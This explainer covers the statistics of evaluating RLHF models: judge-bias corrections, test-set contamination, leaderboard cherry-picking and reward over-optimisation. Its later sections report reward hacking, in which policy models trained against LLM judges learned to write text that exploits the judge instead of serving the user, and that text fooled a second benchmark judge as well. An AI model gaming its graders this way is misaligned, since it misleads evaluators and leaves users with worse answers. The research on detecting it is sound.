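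Whether the correction raises or lowers the raw figure depends on how the judge's two error rates compare. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.80, the same 62% would correspond to a true rate of 70%, because equal error rates pull the result toward 50%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw figure is too high whenever the true rate is below (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity). For the first judge, this threshold is 78%, so the raw figure would overstate nearly any plausible gain from RLHF. The formula assumes two possible verdicts, so the evaluator has to handle ties separately or use Lee and colleagues' extension to more categories.

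### Allowing for uncertain error rates

The evaluator doesn't know the judge's exact error rates, only estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues therefore include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. If people preferred the RLHF answer on m₁ labelled pairs and the SFT answer on m₀, the approximate standard error is

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

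where p is the observed win rate on n prompts, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, so dividing by it magnifies the uncertainty for a weak judge.

Suppose the judge in the example compares 805 pairs, and people label another 200 chosen at random. People prefer the RLHF answer on 100 of the 200, and the judge prefers it on 125.

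| Method | Estimated win rate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62% | ±3.4, ignoring bias |
| Correction formula | 49% | ±11.8 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±6.0 |

The judge's verdicts alone give a precise but wrong estimate. The correction formula removes the bias, but the evaluator would have done better to use only the human labels. The formula would match the human labels here only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both about 0.90. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected rate there is zero, so the number doesn't apply to two closely matched models. With the judge in the table, an interval that narrow would require about 820 human labels, even with unlimited judge verdicts, compared with about 385 without the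 judge.

Prediction-powered inference uses the labels more efficiently:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ · (judge's rate on the full set − judge's rate on the sample)

In the example, λ is about 0.58, so the estimate is 50 + 0.58 × (62 − 62.5), or 49.7%. The human labels determine the level of the estimate, and the judge only corrects for the chance that the sample was unusually easy or hard for the RLHF model. If the judge is useless, the best λ is zero and the estimate is just the human result.

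Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula because it can remain valid when the labelled pairs and the test pairs have different mixes of outcomes, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. This could justify reusing old labels, but equal error rates are a strong assumption for a new RLHF model.

Two methods from 2026 treat the uncertain error rates differently. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. An evaluator can count each of the RLHF model's losses to the SFT model as a failure and set the limit at 50%. If the two models were equally good, the judge in the example would still give the RLHF model an observed win rate of 62.5%. The test adds a margin for the limited numbers of verdicts and labels, so the observed rate must exceed about 68% before the evaluator can conclude that the RLHF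 model is better. That corresponds to a true win rate of about 60%, whereas a test on the 200 human labels alone would need only 56%. Feng and colleagues derive how good a judge must be for their test to beat human labels alone. They acknowledge that prediction-powered methods can detect smaller differences, but they value seeing the judge's error rates explicitly.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate and both of the judge's error rates together. It restricts each error rate to a range that the human labels make plausible, which adds a little bias but lowers random error. This method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were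 scarce.

### When the errors differ between models

The corrections become riskier when an evaluator scores each model separately and uses one set of error rates for both. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments approved more wrong answers after RLHF, and a model judge might do the same. Suppose the SFT and RLHF models are each right half the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from either but rejects 75% of the SFT model's wrong answers and only 55% of the RLHF model's.

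| | SFT model | RLHF model | Apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Judge's raw figure | 57.5% | 67.5% | 10 |
| Corrected with the SFT model's error rates | 50% | 65.4% | 15.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Correcting both models with the SFT model's error rates makes the false gain larger, because the formula divides the remaining bias by J.

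Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this with two models from different developers. On the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's judgments placed Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting those judgments with shared error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval well below zero. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

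Using separate error rates for each model gave an estimate near zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels found the right winner but overstated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval also excluded the true value. None of the methods produced a reliable estimate with a judge this poor.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A clear difference rules out using shared error rates, but they aren't necessarily safe to use without one. On mathematics questions, the two values of J were statistically compatible and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

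People therefore need to label answers from both checkpoints in an RLHF comparison. In a direct pairwise comparison, sensitivity and specificity already describe how the judge treats each model, but they apply only to that pair, so the evaluator should estimate them again after another round of training.

The human labels also have to be more accurate than the judge's verdicts. Lee and colleagues' method treats human judgement as the truth, so any errors that hurried labelers miss will remain in the corrected win rate.

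## Test prompts that leak into training

Evaluators use a win rate to estimate how a model will handle requests it hasn't seen. If the model saw the test prompts in training, the estimate may be too high, a problem researchers call contamination. On a mathematics test, contamination usually means the model has seen the questions with their correct answers. Open-ended prompts have no correct answers, so it's less obvious what a model could gain from seeing them. The timing of the leak also matters because, as with the public act-as prompts, a leak distorts the comparison most when it helps only the RLHF model.

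### What can leak without an answer key

Suppose that the question about tomato seedlings belongs to a test set and also turns up in a developer's training data. The effect depends on what came with it:

| What leaks | How it could raise the win rate | Which model gains |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | The model practises answering it during reinforcement learning | The RLHF model |
| A strong model's answer | The model learns to imitate that answer | Both, if the answer enters during SFT |
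| Preference labels | Training favours whatever labelers liked in answers to this prompt | The RLHF model |
| The style of the test set | The model practises on similar requests | Depends on the stage that uses them |

A leak that affects only the RLHF model can easily happen by accident. About 16% of AlpacaEval's prompts come from Anthropic's helpfulness data, a common source of preferences for RLHF. A developer who uses all of that data for RLHF will train on preference labels for those test prompts, and SFT won't have used any of those labels.

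Leaked answers seem to raise test scores much more than leaked prompts alone. For *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two models with SFT and then GRPO, and deliberately leaked half the questions from six mathematics and science tests. In the SFT leak, the model trained on the questions with a stronger model's answers. In the reinforcement learning leak, it trained on only the questions and received rewards for its own answers. The table gives the average test scores.

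| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean SFT | 38.4 | 33.3 |
| Clean SFT, then clean reinforcement learning | 40.5 | 35.4 |
| Clean SFT, then reinforcement learning with leaked questions | 39.7 | 37.6 |
| SFT with leaked questions and answers | 47.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT with leaked questions and answers, then clean reinforcement learning | 45.5 | 41.7 |

Leaked answers raised the scores after SFT by 8.8 and 7.4 points. Leaked questions without answers changed the scores after reinforcement learning by −0.8 and +2.2 points. The researchers don't consider this a significant effect, but they trained only briefly at this stage.

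The scores also suggest that a leak shared by the models before and after reinforcement learning may not cancel out when they are compared. Reinforcement learning improved Qwen's score by 2.1 points after clean SFT but appeared to lower it by 1.7 points after contaminated SFT, perhaps because the model had less to gain on questions whose answers it had already learned. Llama's apparent gain fell from 2.1 points to 1.0. Two of the six tests have only 30 questions each, so chance could explain these differences, but a leak can evidently hide a benefit of later training as well as exaggerate one.

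### Practising on the style of a test

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured how much a model gains from training data from the same source as the test. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model with identical settings but different shares of Arena data. The rest of the data was Cohere's own instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, which also come from Arena users.

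| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

This experiment used only SFT, yet the third model rated 204 points higher than the first, more than the 176-point gap between InstructGPT and its SFT baseline. A developer who introduced Arena prompts at the RLHF stage could easily mistake a similar gain for an effect of the preference data.

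Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not improve, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. But MMLU is a weak control, because learning to write better answers might not raise a multiple-choice score, regardless of where the training prompts came from. WildBench would have been a better test of general improvement, because its requests are open-ended and come from a different source. Some of the gain may also be real for a developer whose users resemble Arena's visitors.

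Repeated prompts could account for part of it. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. They found that 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. A company with one month's prompts therefore has a small part of the next month's test. Access to the data was also uneven. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

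LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that Arena-Hard is a fixed set with a model judge, so the experiment provides no evidence about human votes on the live site. This is a fair criticism of the original paper's claims about the leaderboard, but it doesn't weaken the result for prompt-set benchmarks, because Arena-Hard is one of the sets developers use to measure RLHF.

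### Picking the best of many versions

A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on it, by scoring many versions and releasing the one that does best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4's release in 2025, and another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard. Arena published scores only for models that companies released, so the public never saw how the rejected versions did.

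As with any choice among checkpoints, part of the top-scoring version's lead is luck, but part may be real if the versions differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, argues that the paper mixes the two. The paper's simulation drew versions of varying strength, so much of the score boost came from finding better models. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of that boost, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

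Through luck alone, the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions will score about 2.2 standard errors too high on average. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a rating is roughly 6 points, so luck adds about 14 points. LMArena reports a similar figure, 11 points, from its own simulation and adds that the bias disappears as new votes arrive.

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live site. They entered the same 8-billion-parameter vision model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069. Each score has a margin of about 20 points, so the difference is only ordinary noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that is more likely to be real.

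With a fixed prompt set, no new votes come in to correct a lucky score. On 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the highest-scoring of ten equally good RLHF checkpoints would score about 3.4 points too high if their errors were independent. The actual bias is probably smaller, because checkpoints from one training run give similar answers. But if the developer reports the highest-scoring RLHF checkpoint and tried only one SFT checkpoint, the whole bias is counted as an effect of RLHF.

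Companies can also enter a version that differs from the one they release to the public. In April 2025, Arena's operators said that the Llama 4 Maverick on their leaderboard had been customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). They said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the public version. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later criticised their first response to the paper for not addressing cherry-picking, which rewards companies for gaming the site and hides how well their other versions did.

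Some of the rules have since changed. In the 2025 reply, the organisers promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark its score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. The rules of 30 April 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, apply a similar mark to any model that a company tested anonymously before release. This mostly corrects for lucky scores. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit the number of versions, for example to three, but the 2026 rules do neither. Arena also still shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models, to help them improve those models, so companies can still train on prompts like the ones their models will face.

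### Leaks that seem forgotten

Test prompts can leak into the base model's pretraining data, before SFT. The SFT and RLHF models both inherit the leak, but it may not help them equally.

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, on another 25 billion tokens of text. They trained each model twice, once on clean text and once with five copies of the test questions from GSM8K (mathematics) and MBPP (programming) added near the beginning. The leak raised scores at first, but by the end of this training the contaminated and clean models scored about the same.

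The researchers then trained each model with either SFT or GRPO on each test's separate training questions, which contained no leaks. The contaminated models again scored higher than the uncontaminated ones, by more than 2 points in nearly every case and by as much as 4. On GSMPlus and HumanEval, two tests that had not leaked, the contaminated models had almost no advantage after SFT but a small one after GRPO. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have helped the models turn some of what they learned from the leak into more general skill, while SFT mostly helped them exploit the leaked items. The advantage specific to the leaked mathematics test grew with model size after SFT but shrank with model size after GRPO.

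These gaps are close to the margin of error. By the researchers' own formula, if two models each answer half of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions correctly, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is 3.8 points. The pattern across several models is stronger evidence than any single gap. GSMPlus is also an imperfect clean test because its questions are edited versions of GSM8K questions, so a model that remembers the originals may have an advantage.

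Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* that SFT can also weaken the effect of a leak. They trained models of up to 344 million parameters from scratch on text that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With more than ten copies, SFT on MATH's training questions made the models worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because they forgot what they had memorised. Their models were much smaller, and this experiment measured how predictable the solutions were, not the share of correct answers. Whether later training restores or weakens the effect of a leak probably depends on the number of copies and the size of the model.

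### How far this applies to open-ended prompts

Neither experiment measured win rates on open-ended prompts. Kocyigit and Yildirim used rewards from fixed rules and caution that human preferences might have different effects. A memorised solution earns full marks on a mathematics test, but a memorised reply to an open-ended prompt wins only if the judge prefers it to the other model's reply.

Models are also less likely to recall an open-ended answer word for word. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the gains from contamination vanished when they reworded the questions or changed the numbers. Making the choice of words more random had a similar effect. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. With 316 copies of the test set in the training text, the largest model lost about 45%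 of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400. Answers to open-ended prompts are often 400 tokens or longer, and evaluators commonly use temperatures well above zero.

However, a model may benefit without recalling a whole answer. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 small database and programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The correct answer depended on an arbitrary pairing of a code with a value, which a model couldn't work out from the task. For each combination of model and task type, Singh trained two adapters (small add-on modules that change a model's behaviour), each on the pairings for a different half of the tasks. Comparing the two adapters on the same task isolates the effect of exposure, because the task is equally hard for both.

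Without the pairing, the models scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Exposure raised the score by 3.2 to 10.7 points across Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. The gain was almost as large on reworded tasks, at 3.2 to 10.3 points, and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when the names and structure of the database or program had changed. Evaluators can't use these figures to correct other benchmarks, because the effect depends on how strong the exposure is, and here the adapters saw each training record 32 times.

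The two sets of results differ on rewording, probably because Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to remember a long chain of exact words, while Singh's had to remember one fact. Learning from a preference label seems closer to remembering one fact. If labelers consistently prefer replies to the seedling question that mention a fan, a model can learn to mention one however the user words the question.

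A developer could test this directly with Singh's design. They would train two RLHF models from the same SFT model, adding half of the test prompts to one model's preference data and the remaining half to the other's. They would then compare each model's win rate on the prompts it had seen with its win rate on those it hadn't. This requires a second RLHF run.

### How test prompts reach the training data

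*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie et al., November 2026) audited four public base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then reproduced other test questions, with their correct answers, that appeared nowhere in the input. One copied a typo, "examble". The researchers recalculated the scores, counting as wrong every question that a model had reproduced in full.

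| Base model | HumanEval problems reproduced | Average score | Average after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash fell from first place to last after the adjustment. The adjustment is harsh, since the model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. Later training also shows signs of leaks. On 9 of 63 agent tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. The earlier Kimi K3 did so on one.

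The audit is strong evidence that some test sets entered the training data. Its claim that the problem has worsened sharply within a month is based on a handful of recent releases, without a comparable series of older base models. All 20 benchmarks have reference answers, so the audit doesn't estimate leakage for open-ended sets. SFT and RLHF models built on a contaminated base model also inherit the contamination, with the uncertain consequences described above.

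For open-ended sets, public chat data is a more obvious source of leaks. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute's paper on its Tülu 3 models, reports that 46.5% of AlpacaEval's prompts overlap with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. The overlap was 19.2% for ShareGPT and 18.3% for the second Open Assistant collection. Some overlap with Open Assistant is expected because AlpacaEval took some of its prompts from that project. A developer may use such data for SFT, preferences, or both, and this choice determines which model benefits.

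Leaks then spread because developers build new datasets out of old ones. *OpenDataArena* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, used language-model agents to trace the sources of 70 popular post-training datasets through their documentation, producing a graph of 411 datasets and 941 links. It found that Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection for reinforcement learning, draws on the Omni-MATH benchmark, and that DeepCoder-Preview draws on the coding test LiveCodeBench. Any dataset that reuses these collections may also contain the test questions without its users knowing. The method relies on honest documentation, so it cannot detect copying that nobody recorded.

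### Searching for leaks

The search that takes the least compute looks for runs of words that appear in both the test prompts and the training data. *Tulu 3* counts a test prompt as leaked if more than half of its tokens lie in eight-token runs that it shares with a single training example. Chang and colleagues sampled about 20 eight-word phrases from each test item and removed any SFT conversation that contained at least half of them. These searches catch trivial edits, such as a mathematics problem with new numbers, but miss paraphrases, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every leak.

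A tool's settings can also cause it to miss leaked prompts. To save time, some tools by default check only every tenth starting position in the training text. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred model, calculates that this setting could miss 7.61% of its test entries, whereas checking every third position would miss none. A search for eight-word runs also can't find shorter prompts, such as AlpacaEval's "What is the capital of Australia?", which has only six words.

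Paraphrase search converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and looks for close neighbours. It finds more matches, but many are false, since two people can independently ask for a pancake recipe. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) compares methods on AlpacaEval. For one training dataset, exact matching flagged 0.25% of the prompts, eight-word overlap flagged none, embedding similarity flagged 46.58%, and a version that also used a language model flagged 13.6%. The Tülu developers tried embeddings but went back to word overlap because they couldn't reliably distinguish a paraphrase from a prompt on a similar subject.

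Both searches require access to the training data, but the continuation test that Qin and colleagues used requires only the base model and a test with a recognisable order. The public act-as list would suit it because the prompts appear in a fixed sequence, so an evaluator could supply the first five and check whether the model writes the sixth. A match is strong evidence of a leak, but Qin and colleagues stress that the absence of a match doesn't prove the data was clean. The test also can't easily detect prompts that leaked in during RLHF, because a tuned model normally stops after its answer.

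Other detectors look for signs that a model is unusually confident about text it has seen, and reinforcement learning weakens these signs. Wang and colleagues tried ten methods on models with leaked SFT data. The best one ranked a leaked question above an unleaked one 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All ten did worse after GRPO. Research on detecting leaks that enter during reinforcement learning is newer. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test bed made by mixing half of the AIME questions into a larger training set, because the researchers knew of no existing one.

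### Keeping the test separate

Developers can delete overlapping prompts from the training data. This has few drawbacks, although the Tülu developers saw small drops in performance after several rounds of it. The drops may reflect the loss of useful examples or the removal of an unfair advantage. Developers don't always extend this filtering to open-ended tests. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) reports that Apple measured overlap with 24 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but filtered its training data against only 12, which did not include these two.

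An evaluator can also keep the prompts private, but then outsiders can't check whether the prompts are sensible or representative and have to trust the evaluator. If the evaluator sends the prompts to a company's servers, the company can record them. The evaluator can avoid this by running both checkpoints on its own computers, but only if the developer shares the weights.

Rewriting public prompts takes less effort than collecting new ones, since a language model can do most of the rewriting. It removed the advantage from leakage in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments but hardly reduced it in *LeakScale*, so evaluators shouldn't rely on it when preference labels may have leaked. A rewritten prompt may also be easier or tidier than the original. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) examines defences of this kind by deliberately contaminating models, in one version by fine-tuning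 them on the test for three passes. An evaluator could do the same with an SFT model and check whether its advantage disappears on the rewritten prompts.

The best protection is to write new prompts after both checkpoints are finished. The evaluator then has to pay for new prompts and judgements, and can't compare the results with older published scores. The lost comparison matters little for measuring RLHF, because both checkpoints can answer the new prompts. Some new prompts will still repeat old ones, as happened on Arena, so the evaluator should remove close copies of public prompts.

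Even a few hundred new prompts can reveal a problem with a public set. Suppose the RLHF model beats the SFT model on 65% of 800 public prompts but on only 57% of 400 new prompts of the same kinds. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the 8-point drop. Either the public prompts leaked into the RLHF stage or the new ones differ in some way the evaluator missed. Until the evaluator finds out which, 57% is the safer estimate of the RLHF model's win rate on new requests.

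## When training raises the judge's score and not the quality

Using new prompts ensures that a model hasn't been trained on the test questions, but RLHF has still trained it against something very similar to the judge. Training raises a predicted preference score, and the benchmark then grades the model's responses by preference. If the reward model and the benchmark's judge both give higher scores to responses with reassuring openings, the trained model will write such openings and win, whether or not the advice that follows is good. Some developers also evaluate models with the reward model itself, as Amazon's did when they tracked its score on benchmark prompts during training.

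Lambert distinguishes this problem, over-optimisation, from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Testing on new prompts reveals overfitting but not over-optimisation, because an over-optimised model scores higher on new prompts too. The score itself is a flawed measure of quality, so adding prompts only makes the estimate of that score more precise.

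### A reward model in place of people

To study over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of a model's answers at many points in training, and paying people to judge them each time is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy with PPO and scored its answers with both reward models during training.

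The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that this formula fitted the gold score:

gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

The starting SFT model scores zero. A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β means that the gain runs out sooner. The formula gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The whole gain is gone at e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start. (The formula doesn't hold very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.)

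The table shows one curve with invented values, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The proxy's score is assumed to rise by 0.6 for each unit of distance, since Gao and colleagues found that it rose roughly in a straight line.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 2.7 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 64 | 4.8 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 144 | 7.2 | 0.04 |

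A developer who trusts the proxy and trains to a distance of 8 gets a model no better than the one at 1.7, although its proxy score is almost five times as high. The model at 8 is still better than the SFT model, so a win rate above 50% against the SFT checkpoint can't show that training stopped in time. The evaluator has to compare the final model with earlier RLHF checkpoints to find that out.

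Larger proxies had about the same α but a smaller β. In the example, lowering β to 0.15 raises the peak gold score from 0.90 to 1.55 and moves it from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3, so a moderately better reward model allows much more training before the gold score starts to fall. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given distance. It worked like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

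The gold reward model also makes mistakes. In one example, the researchers picked the answer with the highest proxy score from more and more candidates, without training the language model. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy scored "A sponge" at 0.23 and an answer about a tornado at 0.90. The gold model correctly scored the sponge above the tornado, but it scored an answer about a pothole even higher. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, which is another way ordinary RLHF can go wrong.

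### The same curve elsewhere

The rise and fall also appears with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate medical test. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak.

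Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a constant bias couldn't produce this pattern. If Claude were simply too strict, its scores would be lower throughout but wouldn't fall while the other judge's rose. They admit that this argument doesn't rule out a judge whose errors change as the answers change.

As a remedy, they left out a random part of the criteria at each step so that the model couldn't rely on any one criterion. On the science test, this raised the average score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. The unmodified run had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it there would have worked better than continuing with the remedy.

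Dropping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models trained with DPO and related methods decline in a similar way, sometimes before completing one pass through the preference data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, it grows roughly as

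√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the start brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 22%. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model closely, but these experiments selected or reweighted a fixed model's answers. Whether it holds as well for PPO is an open question.

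### How much of the gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three preference datasets. To separate the effect of length from other changes, they grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared the rewards before and after PPO within each band.

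"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they were to a target length. Simulated annotators from AlpacaFarm then compared each trained model with its supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model on 500 prompts per dataset.

| Dataset | Average tokens, SFT | Average tokens, PPO | Reward gain not due to length | PPO win rate | Length-only win rate |
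|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 | 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 | 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 59 | 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

Each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the test did not detect a difference between the two kinds of reward. An evaluator who saw only the 58% for WebGPT could not have known that a reward model trained on human preferences had added so little.

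The 2.0% figure is less reliable because PPO lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few length bands contained answers from both models. A stronger KL penalty left more overlap, and the share was then 15.1%.

Length alone doesn't explain the annotators' choices. The length-only model for WebGPT averaged 118 tokens per answer and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight answers from the SFT model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Training for length must therefore have changed something else as well. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to write longer answers. Some of the improvement may therefore have been real, even though the reward depended only on length.

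The researchers trace most of the problem to the reward models. On WebGPT, the reward model picked the preferred answer in 61.5% of test pairs. After they balanced the training data so that longer answers were not more likely to be preferred, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than guessing.

RLHF doesn't always make answers longer; NVIDIA's model, for example, became less wordy. But a reward model can favour other superficial features. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Correcting for length doesn't remove a bias towards apologies, flattery or stock phrases.

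### A stronger judge and a more serious failure

A judge that reasons before it gives a score might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this idea with a design based on Gao and colleagues' work. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its judgements to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning judges learned to give only the score. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score, and were then trained with reinforcement learning.

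The researchers used these judges to train the public instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B for up to 1,200 steps. The experiment therefore measures the effect of further training on top of any preference training the models had already received.

Non-reasoning judges produced the familiar curve, in which the training judge's scores approached the maximum of 9 while the gold judge's scores rose and then dropped sharply. Larger judges delayed the drop, but neither they nor a KL penalty at any of four strengths prevented it. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance, but both these experiments and those of Gao and colleagues suggest that developers shouldn't rely on it.

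With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By the standard Gao and colleagues had introduced, the training was a success.

Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 answers from the model trained from Llama 3.1 8B. The model had learned to write text that exploited the judge instead of doing what the user asked, and it did so consistently. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against such text, but the judge still gave the answers high scores.

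The trick also worked on a public benchmark. Liu and colleagues ran the model on Arena-Hard v2 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They tested a second Llama model the same way, which they had trained using a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers.

| Model | Creative writing, against Gemini 2.0 Flash | Hard prompts, against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a judge that scores single answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
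| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a judge that compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

An 8-billion-parameter model appeared to match o3 and outperform a much larger related model. These scores include Arena-Hard's adjustment for style. Without it, the model trained on pairs scored 99.2% and 97.2%, so the adjustment removed only a small part of the false gain.

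### Why the second judge missed it

GPT-4.1 had taken no part in the training. It also saw different prompts and compared pairs of answers, whereas the gold judge had scored single answers. Liu and colleagues reasonably treat this as a demanding test of whether the exploit would transfer, but the two judges were less independent than they look because OpenAI made both. The experiment did not include a judge from another company. Arena-Hard also offers Gemini 2.5, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce.

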